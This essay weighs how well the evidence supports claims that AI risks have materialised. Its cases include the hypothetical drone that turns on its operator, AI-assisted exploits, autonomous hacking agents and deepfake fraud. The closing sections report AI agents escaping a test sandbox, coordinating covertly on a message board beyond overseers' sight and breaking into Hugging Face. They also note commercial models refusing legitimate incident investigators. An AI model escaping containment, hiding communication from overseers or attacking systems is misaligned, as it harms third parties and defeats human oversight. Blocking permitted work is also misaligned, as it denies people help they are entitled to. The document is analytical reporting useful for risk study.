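In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a person giving final approval. According to PolitiFact, he said training had taught the drone to value destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. He said that after further training not to attack the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

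The society published the story in its summary of the conference, and a screenshot spread on social media. News sites picked it up, including Task & Purpose, which ran *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. The word "killed" made it easy to imagine a real death, but even in this version nobody had died, so a careful reader would have placed the risk at "demonstrated in a test".

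There was no simulation either. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had "mis-spoken" and had been describing a thought experiment that came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his clarification, "We've never run that experiment". According to iGuRu, the conference took place on 23 and 24 May, so the correction came nine or ten days after he spoke. The War Zone reports that Hamilton contacted the society himself.

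The useful check was to ask when the test took place, which system the Air Force used and who had the results. Asking who benefits would not have exposed this mistake, because Hamilton had no product to sell and was urging his audience not to rely too much on AI. He was also the official who should have known. As soon as the press asked about a simulation, an Air Force spokesperson, quoted in a copy of the news story on SemiWiki, denied that there had been one.

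The correction moves the risk back from "demonstrated in a test" to "projected". Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. A thought experiment is a legitimate way to argue that a reward for destroying targets could turn a system against the person withholding permission, but it isn't evidence that any system has behaved that way.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries explosives and can circle an area before striking. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report to the UN Security Council, describes an offensive in Libya a year earlier in which forces of the government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people rests on a few phrases in that passage.

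The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's wording. The panel wrote that unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator.

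Each phrase leaves open whether a drone chose its own target. "Or" means that ordinary remote-controlled aircraft may have made all the attacks. "Remotely engaged" suggests a person at the controls, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon choosing its own targets. "Programmed to" describes what the drones could do, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one during the attacks. The panel also did not say whether anyone was hurt, as The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* pointed out.

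The passage attracted wide attention only at the end of May, almost twelve weeks after the letter's date. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers. The next sentence added that "if confirmed" this would probably be the first known use of a weapon based on machine learning to kill.

More than five years later, no confirmation or correction has settled the matter. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports the manufacturer's denial, but the company has an obvious reason to deny the accusation. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for military law at West Point, refers to a "possible use". The AI Incident Database files a New York Times story under the title "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to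 Hunt down Libyan Soldiers", which keeps the contradiction between "autonomous" and "remotely" in the panel's wording.

PromptLock's creators and Hamilton could correct the record at once because they knew what had happened and had reason to explain it. In Libya, the soldiers who launched the drones know what happened, but they have little reason to talk. Records of the control signals, or data from a recovered drone, might show whether a person chose the targets. Without such evidence, nobody else knows, and the story is no better supported after five years of repetition.

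### Google's report of an AI-developed exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. This one used a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

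Google's analysts had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working attack. They based this on the exploit's code, which was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and included an invented score on the standard scale for rating a flaw's severity. The analysts did not identify the model, but they did not believe it was Google's Gemini.

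The tutorial-style notes and the made-up severity score are strong evidence that a model wrote the script, since a criminal has little reason to write either. But they barely change the odds that a model also found the flaw. If the criminals had found it themselves and then asked a chatbot to write the script, the notes and score would have been about as likely to appear, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are nearly equal.

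Google also cited the type of flaw as evidence that AI helped discover it. The developer had written an exception into the authentication check that contradicted the check's purpose. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe inputs and tend to miss such mistakes, while language models are good at noticing them. An older automated tool is therefore unlikely to have found the flaw, but a person reading the code carefully could have.

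The harm is also less certain than some coverage suggested. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, but The Next Web reported that the planned mass attack had been prevented. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered. The attack may therefore have failed because Google intervened, because the criminals made mistakes, or both. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* points out that the exploit also required a valid username and password.

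This was a much stronger case than PromptLock. The code belonged to criminals who planned to use it on real victims. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which could then confirm it, and a patch followed. Outsiders could not check the rest because Google did not name the group or the tool. The case is also weak evidence about uplift, because by Google's account the group already had a strong record of mass attacks and might have found another way in without AI.

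Google said this was the first time *it had identified* such an exploit. There may well have been earlier cases, because criminals who deleted the notes and the invented score would have left far less to find.

### Two stronger cases from autumn 2026

Two announcements in November rested on better evidence. In both cases the attackers had left a server exposed to the internet, so investigators could examine the attackers' tools directly instead of relying on the style of the code.

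*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google found and called exploit_agent. It compared widely used web software before and after each security update to work out what the update had fixed. Then exploit_agent wrote an exploit and ran it automatically against systems that might not have installed the update. The server that held exploit_agent also held data stolen from victims, and comments in the code were in Russian. Two months earlier, Google had said in its previous quarterly report that it had not seen any fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

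*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believed no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The stolen data is strong evidence that the operators had broken into somebody's systems, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent did so, because the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and searching networks. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

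Amazon's case is better documented. On 10 September its investigators found an open server running Cairn, a free framework that coordinates several AI agents, and could read the attacker's instructions and the agents' output. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attacker supplied the internet addresses of universities in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine), and that the agents chose the steps.

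Most of their attempts failed. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers, and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations. They succeeded against MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, by finding a flaw that let them write files in places that should have been off limits.

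Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, explains that the 11 minutes ran from mapping the program to writing files on the server. The agents gained full control only in a later session, according to Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. Zorz also reports that in one session the human operator connected the agents to a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there. The claim that the agents worked "on their own" is therefore fair for the first break-in but not for the whole campaign.

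Outsiders could check important parts of the account. MONAI Label's maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaw, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its public list of flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA listed it three days after Amazon's announcement and may have relied on that announcement, so the listing is weaker confirmation than a statement from one of the universities would be. Amazon did not name the universities. Other investigators have found Cairn in different attacks. For example, Google found it in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector, and the security company Gambit found it in break-ins at online retailers. These findings make the university case much less surprising, but they don't verify it.

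Nobody has shown that the universities would have been safe without AI. The type of flaw was familiar, and a skilled person might have found it. But the logs show that AI agents found a previously unknown flaw and used it against a real victim without a person directing each step.

It is uncertain which of these attacks came first. Amazon dates the campaign it reported to 8 September. Google announced exploit_agent earlier but gave no clear date for its first successful attack. Gambit's study of Cairn had already appeared in September. Google's "first" is best understood as the first case Google had found.

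### Grading a report

A simple scale can record how well the evidence supports a claim that a risk has reached the real world.

| Grade | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Unfounded | The source has withdrawn the claim or never had evidence for it | The drone story; the 80% ransomware figure |
| 1: Test only | The system exists, but only researchers or consenting testers have used it | PromptLock |
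| 2: Possible | Something real happened, but the evidence fits an explanation without the claimed use of AI equally well | Kargu-2 |
| 3: Probable | There was a real attempt or victim and specific evidence of AI, but outsiders can't check AI's part or the harm | Google's May exploit; exploit_agent |
| 4: Confirmed | Direct records show what the AI did, and someone else has confirmed central facts | Amazon's university case, narrowly |

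Each grade applies to one precisely worded claim, because a report can support some claims better than others. "Criminals used AI to write a zero-day exploit" gets a 3 based on Google's May evidence. "AI discovered the flaw" is closer to a 2, since a person could have found the flaw before using AI to write the exploit.

The grade measures confidence and the stage of arrival measures how far the risk has progressed, so they should appear together, with a separate note on uplift. Google's May exploit would be "attempted, grade 3" and Amazon's case would be "succeeded, grade 4".

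Whoever assigns a grade should also write down the date and what would change the grade. Exploit_agent could move up to grade 4 if one of the French websites whose data was on the server published logs that matched Google's account of the break-in. If those logs showed that someone had guessed a password, that break-in would no longer count as evidence of an autonomous attack.

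## Telling isolated cases from routine occurrence

A confirmed case shows that a harm can happen, but not that it happens often. A bank that has lost money to one voice-cloning scam can't tell from that loss whether to expect another next week or in ten years. Investigators have to measure how often the harm occurs to decide whether the risk has become routine, which is the last stage of arrival.

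### Five measures of how common a harm is

Prevalence is the most direct measure, provided that the denominator is defined the same way each year. A bank could count how many of every 100,000 calls to its customer service line use a cloned voice. If it checked all calls one year and only suspicious ones the next, the rate would rise sharply even if criminals were using cloned voices no more often.

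Investigators can also work out AI's share of all harm of the same type. Suppose a police force records 1,000 frauds in one year, 50 of them involving AI, and 2,000 the next year, 80 of them involving AI. AI-related fraud has risen by 60%, but its share has fallen from 5% to 4% because other fraud has grown faster. AI therefore can't be the main reason fraud doubled. A headline about the 60% rise would be accurate but would mislead most readers about the cause.

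Criminals who want money will repeat a crime only if it pays, so the cost of each attempt matters too. Suppose one scam call in 2,000 succeeds and brings in $10,000, an average of $5 a call. A criminal who spends $50 worth of time on each call loses money. One whose software makes each call for $1 gains an average of $4 a call, and so has a strong incentive to make many calls.

Low cost makes routine use possible but doesn't prove that it is happening. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. No wave of similar calls followed before the November election, so something other than cost probably deterred people, such as fear of prosecution or doubt that the calls would work.

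Harm is easier to stop when fewer independent actors cause it. A single set of arrests may end a run of 100 thefts if one gang is committing them all, but not if 100 gangs are committing one each. The variety of break-ins involving the Cairn agent framework suggests that several groups used it, though one group could have carried out more than one of the attacks.

Finally, investigators can look at how skilled the perpetrators are. Few people are experts in any given crime, which limits how often it can happen. That limit disappears once untrained people can commit it, so useful signs include the sale of ready-made kits and arrests of people who could not have done the work themselves. The ability to make biological weapons has not spread to untrained people in this way.

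### Impersonation fraud

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) urgently to a supplier in Hungary, and the chief executive did. He had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the *Wall Street Journal* that criminals had used AI to imitate the voice.

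The theft was real, but the public evidence that AI was used was mostly the executive's recollection of how the caller had sounded. A talented mimic might have fooled him as well, so AI involvement is probable but not confirmed.

The evidence was better in the case of Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Believing they were real, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police investigated, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

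Arup lost about 100 times as much as the energy company, which shows how large a single loss can be. But two cases five years apart don't show how often this crime happens. It could happen once every few years, or every day to companies too embarrassed to report it.

The newest official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. At about 61 a day, these complaints are routine.

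It is less clear what the complaints were about. SecureWorld's *FBI* says that IC3 counted complaints with an "AI-related descriptor", and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes them as reports that "referenced AI". The count therefore depends on what victims noticed and wrote down. It leaves out anyone who never realised that a voice or photograph was fake, and it could include people who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" scheme that used no AI.

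SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI also thinks the figure may be too low, and it probably is. But it would be a minimum only if every complaint counted really involved AI.

The FBI's category is also much wider than the Arup type of fraud, covering fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as cloned voices and videos. The totals therefore support the claim that AI-related fraud is routine in the United States, but they don't show how much of it involves a cloned voice or face.

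AI's share depends on the denominator:

| Measure | AI-related | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| All other losses | $261 million | $12.3 billion | 2.1% |

Another option is to count only complaints about fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that about 453,000 of the million complaints concerned "cyber-enabled fraud". If all the AI-related complaints belong in that group, they make up 4.9% of it. All of these shares are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which total it is based on.

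The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with about $20,000 for other complaints. This gap may reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI, since about 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, in which victims often hand over their savings whether or not the criminal uses AI. It would be fairer to compare investment frauds that used AI with those that did not. Better still, a bank could record every attempted impersonation, including the failures, and compare how often customers paid when the voice was synthetic and when it was a person's.

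The figures also can't show a trend yet. As PPC Land notes, the FBI previously included AI cases in its general fraud categories, so there is no earlier year to compare. Total complaints rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532. If they rise by 17% again in 2026, it would take about 26,200 AI-related complaints to keep the share at 2.2%. This means 25,000 AI-related complaints would be a record number but a smaller share than in 2025. Publicity about AI scams will also make victims more likely to mention AI, which would raise both the count and the share even if criminals changed nothing.

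The FBI's totals also give little information about the perpetrators. A few large scam operations or thousands of amateurs could be responsible for most of the 22,364 complaints. The police would need a different response in each case.

### Election deepfakes in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, to mislead voters on a large scale. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) reports that many had predicted the US presidential race would be the first "AI election". According to PolitiFact, 16 states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many of which required labels on synthetic media published close to polling day.

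These warnings claimed both that people would make many political fakes and that the fakes would change how people voted. Researchers can test the first claim by counting fakes, but even a perfect count would not show whether the fakes changed votes.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found just 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, VICE reports. In the United States, the News Literacy Project catalogued about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and found that about 6% of them were AI-generated. The rest relied on older methods, such as real photographs with false captions. The examples weren't a random sample, but the percentage is more informative than a count of 60 fakes alone, because it shows how little of the misinformation fact-checkers saw was AI-generated.

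Counts of public posts miss what people send each other privately. A trader in Jaipur told NPR (2024) that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes during India's election, and no researcher watching public posts would have seen those messages. The true number of fakes was higher than the studies found, though nobody knows by how much.

The Turing researchers found almost no evidence that the fakes affected votes, and noted that they mostly reached people who already agreed with their message. Abundance Institute's *Part V* examined about 42 weeks of American data and found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the electoral process or changed the outcome. The Abundance Institute promotes new technology, so it had some interest in finding no harm, but the Turing Institute's similar finding makes the result more credible.

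Neither study measured how exposure to a fake affected anyone's vote, so both could have missed a small effect. The Turing finding about audiences is still a good reason to expect a small effect, since a fake can't win over someone who already supported the side it favors.

The number of political deepfakes is easily confused with their effect, as a case from Indonesia shows. NPR describes a video in which the party Golkar used AI to make Suharto, a dictator who died in 2008, endorse its candidates. Soon afterwards, Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency. The video belongs in a database of political deepfakes, but few viewers can have believed that Suharto was alive, and the victory is not evidence that the video won any votes.

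NPR also quotes a claim that AI had polluted the information environment so much that "people just started to give up". That would be a harm even if it changed no votes. To test the claim, researchers would need to survey voters repeatedly on whether they trust real recordings, and compare them with a group that had seen few fakes.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The US midterms of November 2026 produced much better data, because a group of academics had been tracking political advertising all year. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how they identified ads made or enhanced with AI. They followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and checked ads that staff had flagged because they seemed to use AI. Greenwood (2026) reports their October total in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on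 AI-Generated Ads*, and Deck (2026) reports the post-election figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| When in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million |

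The project says its totals are underestimates because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and many uses of AI leave no visible trace. In September, 69% of the ads it had identified had no disclaimer, so a search for labelled ads alone would have missed them.

Some of the increase may come from a broader search. In May the staff were looking for deepfakes, but by September they were looking for other AI visuals too. They could therefore have counted an ad with an AI-generated picture of an empty factory in September but missed it in May. For the same reason, the totals measure the use of AI in advertising, not the number of deceptive fakes.

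Deck reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024. Almost any real use of AI would have been an enormous multiple of that, so a share of total spending is easier to interpret.

In May, AI ads accounted for about 1% of spending, based on the total of just under $2 billion for congressional and governors' races in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts total spending above $7 billion by late October, so even the $187 million would be less than 2.7% of that total. It would be 1.6% of the $11.6 billion that the tracking company AdImpact projected for the whole cycle, as reported in TV Technology's *Study*.

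The spending totals behind the two shares don't cover exactly the same races, so the change in share is approximate. Spending on AI ads rose more than ninefold in under six months, while their share of all spending rose less than threefold, and perhaps by little more than half. Most of the rise in AI ad spending happened because campaigns spend most of their money just before an election.

By the other measures, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Sponsors on both sides used it, although 80% of the ads found by September were pro-Republican and 11% were pro-Democratic. But the number of ads overstates the number of sponsors. A separate PolitiFact article describes six ads from one group, Citizens for Sanity, that used AI-generated content to mock James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

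### Whether the ads changed votes

Talarico won despite being among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that his victory came amid heavy Republican losses across the country. Republican supporters had made most of the AI ads.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI ads decide elections, but it can't show that they had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them. Sponsors also aim their attacks at candidates who have a chance of winning, so even an effective ad will often target someone who goes on to win. An effect of half a percentage point would be too small to distinguish from everything else that moves an election.

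To measure how an AI-generated attack ad affects voters, researchers would need to show it to randomly chosen voters and compare them with similar voters who hadn't seen it. To find out what AI adds, they would also need a third group that saw an ordinary attack ad with the same message. Researchers at Utah Valley University did something close to this. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, deepfakes influenced opinion about as much as real recordings did.

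A deepfake lets a campaign invent a damaging remark that its opponent never made, so AI adds something even if a real video of such a remark would have the same effect. The study therefore suggests that deepfakes could do harm, but it doesn't show how often they did in 2026.

AI-made political advertising was rare in 2024 and had become routine in the United States by November 2026, so people who predicted a flood of it were early by about one election. But nobody has shown that it changed an election result in either year.

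### Job losses, a risk without a first incident

Nobody can identify the first person who lost a job to AI. Some companies mention AI when they announce layoffs, but a company that hired too many people may blame AI rather than admit its mistake.

Researchers therefore estimate what employment would have been without AI, usually by looking at a group that AI has affected less. This method is called *difference-in-differences* because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI fall from 100 to 94 while jobs in other occupations rise from 100 to 108, employment in the exposed group is 13% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (94 ÷ 108 ≈ 0.87), although it fell by only 6%. The result is valid only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

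The best-known finding of this kind comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The comparison took account of each company's overall hiring, so an employer cutting staff across all occupations would not produce the result.

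*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) compares companies rather than occupations. Among about 285,000 American firms, junior employment fell at those that had adopted generative AI relative to those that had not, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior staff rather than dismissing more. But companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and some may have been planning to cut junior jobs anyway.

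Other studies from the same year found no clear effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale examined how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States was changing and found no sign of wide disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

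These findings conflict less than they appear to. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, total employment in that occupation falls by only about 1%, which a study of all workers could easily miss. The Danish study also mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it was poorly suited to detecting a drop in hiring.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, July 2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to classify 321 occupations as more or less exposed to AI. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, conclude that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

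That conclusion needs some caution. The effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and absent among top earners. Low-paid Americans had seen unusually fast wage growth during the labour shortages after the pandemic. If that growth then slowed more in the exposed occupations as it returned to normal, the slowdown could look like an effect of AI. Usage records from a single company may also misclassify occupations whose workers prefer another company's model.

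### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published the largest estimate so far. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path.

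White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, which is consistent with Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's findings.

The estimate compares white-collar employment with its past trend, so it is very sensitive to the trend assumed. The gap is about 4.5% of the expected total and has had about seven years to build up. The whole gap would disappear if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than before the pandemic. The report names two possible reasons for such a slowdown, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and presents AI only as a possible cause of the gap.

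The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, so a general recession can't explain the decline. But nurses and builders are a poor comparison group for office workers, because interest rates and the hiring boom affected their industries differently.

The report's comparison of job advertisements is more telling. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed across the broader economy. A general fall in hiring would lower this share only if employers cut entry-level jobs more than others, but they often do that in a downturn. The average also includes the boom years, when employers may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

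The organisations' interests don't settle the matter, because they could favour either overstating or understating AI's effect. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training. A large effect of AI would strengthen the case for that work. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which might welcome proof that AI is powerful but not want to be blamed for unemployment.

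It is now probable that AI has reduced hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations, since studies with different comparison groups point the same way. It is not established that AI has reduced national employment by 1.5 million jobs, and the report doesn't claim this. Later hiring data may help separate the causes. If interest rates are mainly responsible, hiring should recover in exposed and unexposed occupations alike when rates fall. If AI is responsible, the hiring gap should keep widening in the occupations where AI use grows fastest, even at companies that are hiring again.

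## Deciding when to warn and getting the warning acted on

It may take years of hiring data to establish how many of the missing white-collar jobs are due to AI. A government that wants to advise school-leavers on careers can't wait that long, so it has to decide whether a rough probability is high enough to act on.

A simple rule compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would avert if the risk turned out to be real. Acting is worthwhile on average when

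probability > cost of acting ÷ loss averted

If acting costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A warning can therefore be right even when the harm probably won't happen. Someone who ignores ten separate risks, each with a 10% chance of happening, loses 20 on average, while acting on all ten costs only 10.

The rule also works with imprecise estimates. In an earlier calculation, one indication could raise a 5% probability to anywhere between 14% and 49%. Although that range is wide, every figure in it is above 5%, so the decision is the same throughout.

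A warning may avert much less than the total loss. If a warning about a flaw in hospital software comes after criminals have done half the damage, it can avert at most the other half, and the threshold for warning doubles.

### How false alarms change the sum

A threshold as low as 5% produces many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 risk claims, 50 were true, and the indicator appeared for 40 of the true claims and 95 of the false ones. Warning every time it appeared would cost 135 and avert losses of 800, a net gain of 665. But 70% of the warnings would be false, and recipients might reasonably conclude that the system was usually wrong.

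The threshold for warning rises when fewer people act on warnings. Suppose a warning still costs 1 but only half of the people who could prevent the harm respond. The warning then averts a loss of 10 instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 10%. A false alarm can also weaken later warnings. That damage, *d*, occurs only when the warning is false, so the threshold becomes (cost + *d*) ÷ (loss averted + *d*).

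| Situation | Calculation | Warn above |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds, and false alarms do no lasting damage | 1 ÷ 20 | 5% |
| Only half respond | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Each false alarm does lasting damage worth 1 | 2 ÷ 21 | 10% |
| Each false alarm does lasting damage worth 4 | 5 ÷ 24 | 21% |

Raising the threshold for every response would lead to more misses, so it is usually better to start with a low-cost response. Asking a specialist to look at a strange log might cost 0.02, which is worthwhile at a probability of 0.1% if doing so could avert the same loss. Stopping an experiment for a day costs more, and a public warning costs more still. An unnecessary private question also does little damage to people's trust in the next public warning.

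The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If acting would avert a loss a million times as large as the loss it causes, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred-million risk. Almost any frightening argument would then justify acting, including arguments for opposite policies.

### Acting on capability or waiting for harm

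People who want to act early think a worrying test result can be reason enough to do so. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, defended this view in March 2025 when he criticised the company's post on its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under the rule above, requiring such evidence would put the threshold close to 100%, which makes sense only if a precaution is nearly as bad as the harm it prevents.

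That was a critic's reading of the post, and OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious in practice. In 2025 the company added safeguards based on test results alone, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections.

Events in the months before the Hugging Face intrusion support Brundage's side. The Decoder notes that the 44 agent incidents METR published in May 2026 already included escapes from test environments. Tests had also shown that the newest models could carry out long hacking operations.

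One argument for waiting is that precautions have drawbacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among those who would rather make society resilient to many possible harms than restrict AI because of uncertain forecasts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how restrictions hindered its staff when they tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. The company added that this was not an argument against safety measures.

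Observed harm also shows more precisely what to fix. A hacking score can show that a model is dangerous, but not that a company left its monitoring off during tests. OpenAI acted on that weakness only after the intrusion. Learning this way is tolerable only when the first harm is small.

Part of the disagreement is about probabilities, and better tests could narrow that part. The rest is about how much burden a precaution is worth, and the answer can differ from one precaution to the next. Monitoring every test takes little effort and is easy to undo, so evidence of a capability is enough to justify it. Banning a type of model burdens many people who would never misuse it, so it needs stronger evidence or a much larger potential loss.

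### Eight weeks of signals

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment in which they were taking a hacking test, coordinated, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to communicate without permission and about 700 joined the attack.

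The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event | Days since first observation |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 32 |
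| 5 July | A second alert follows a system failure; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July | 40 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 51 |
| 19 July | A third alert starts the investigation that finds the cause | 54 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 56 |

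OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to get from the first observation, which it dates to "around" 26 May, to the 19 July alert that exposed the problem. That alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

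The lead time depends on which event counts as the harm. If the late-May observation was a usable warning, it came about 46 days before the main intrusion in July. But on 26 May, agents in a separate experiment had already used Hugging Face users' login credentials, exposed online, to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. If unauthorised use of an account counts as the harm, there was little or no lead time.

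### Why the early signals led nowhere

The people who saw the signals did not all know what the others had seen. By 27 June, responders at OpenAI had worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the message board and moving around the network. Eight days later, the leaders who handled the 5 July alert still did not know that the board existed or that the communication on it was significant.

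The June alert probably looked less serious because the agents were supposed to be hacking. Responders who traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test had what looked like an innocent explanation. This explained the agents' skill but not their activity outside the assigned target.

Familiarity with earlier incidents may have made the problem worse. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff tried to patch each escape (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Past escapes that did no harm can make the next one seem routine, even when the models have become more capable.

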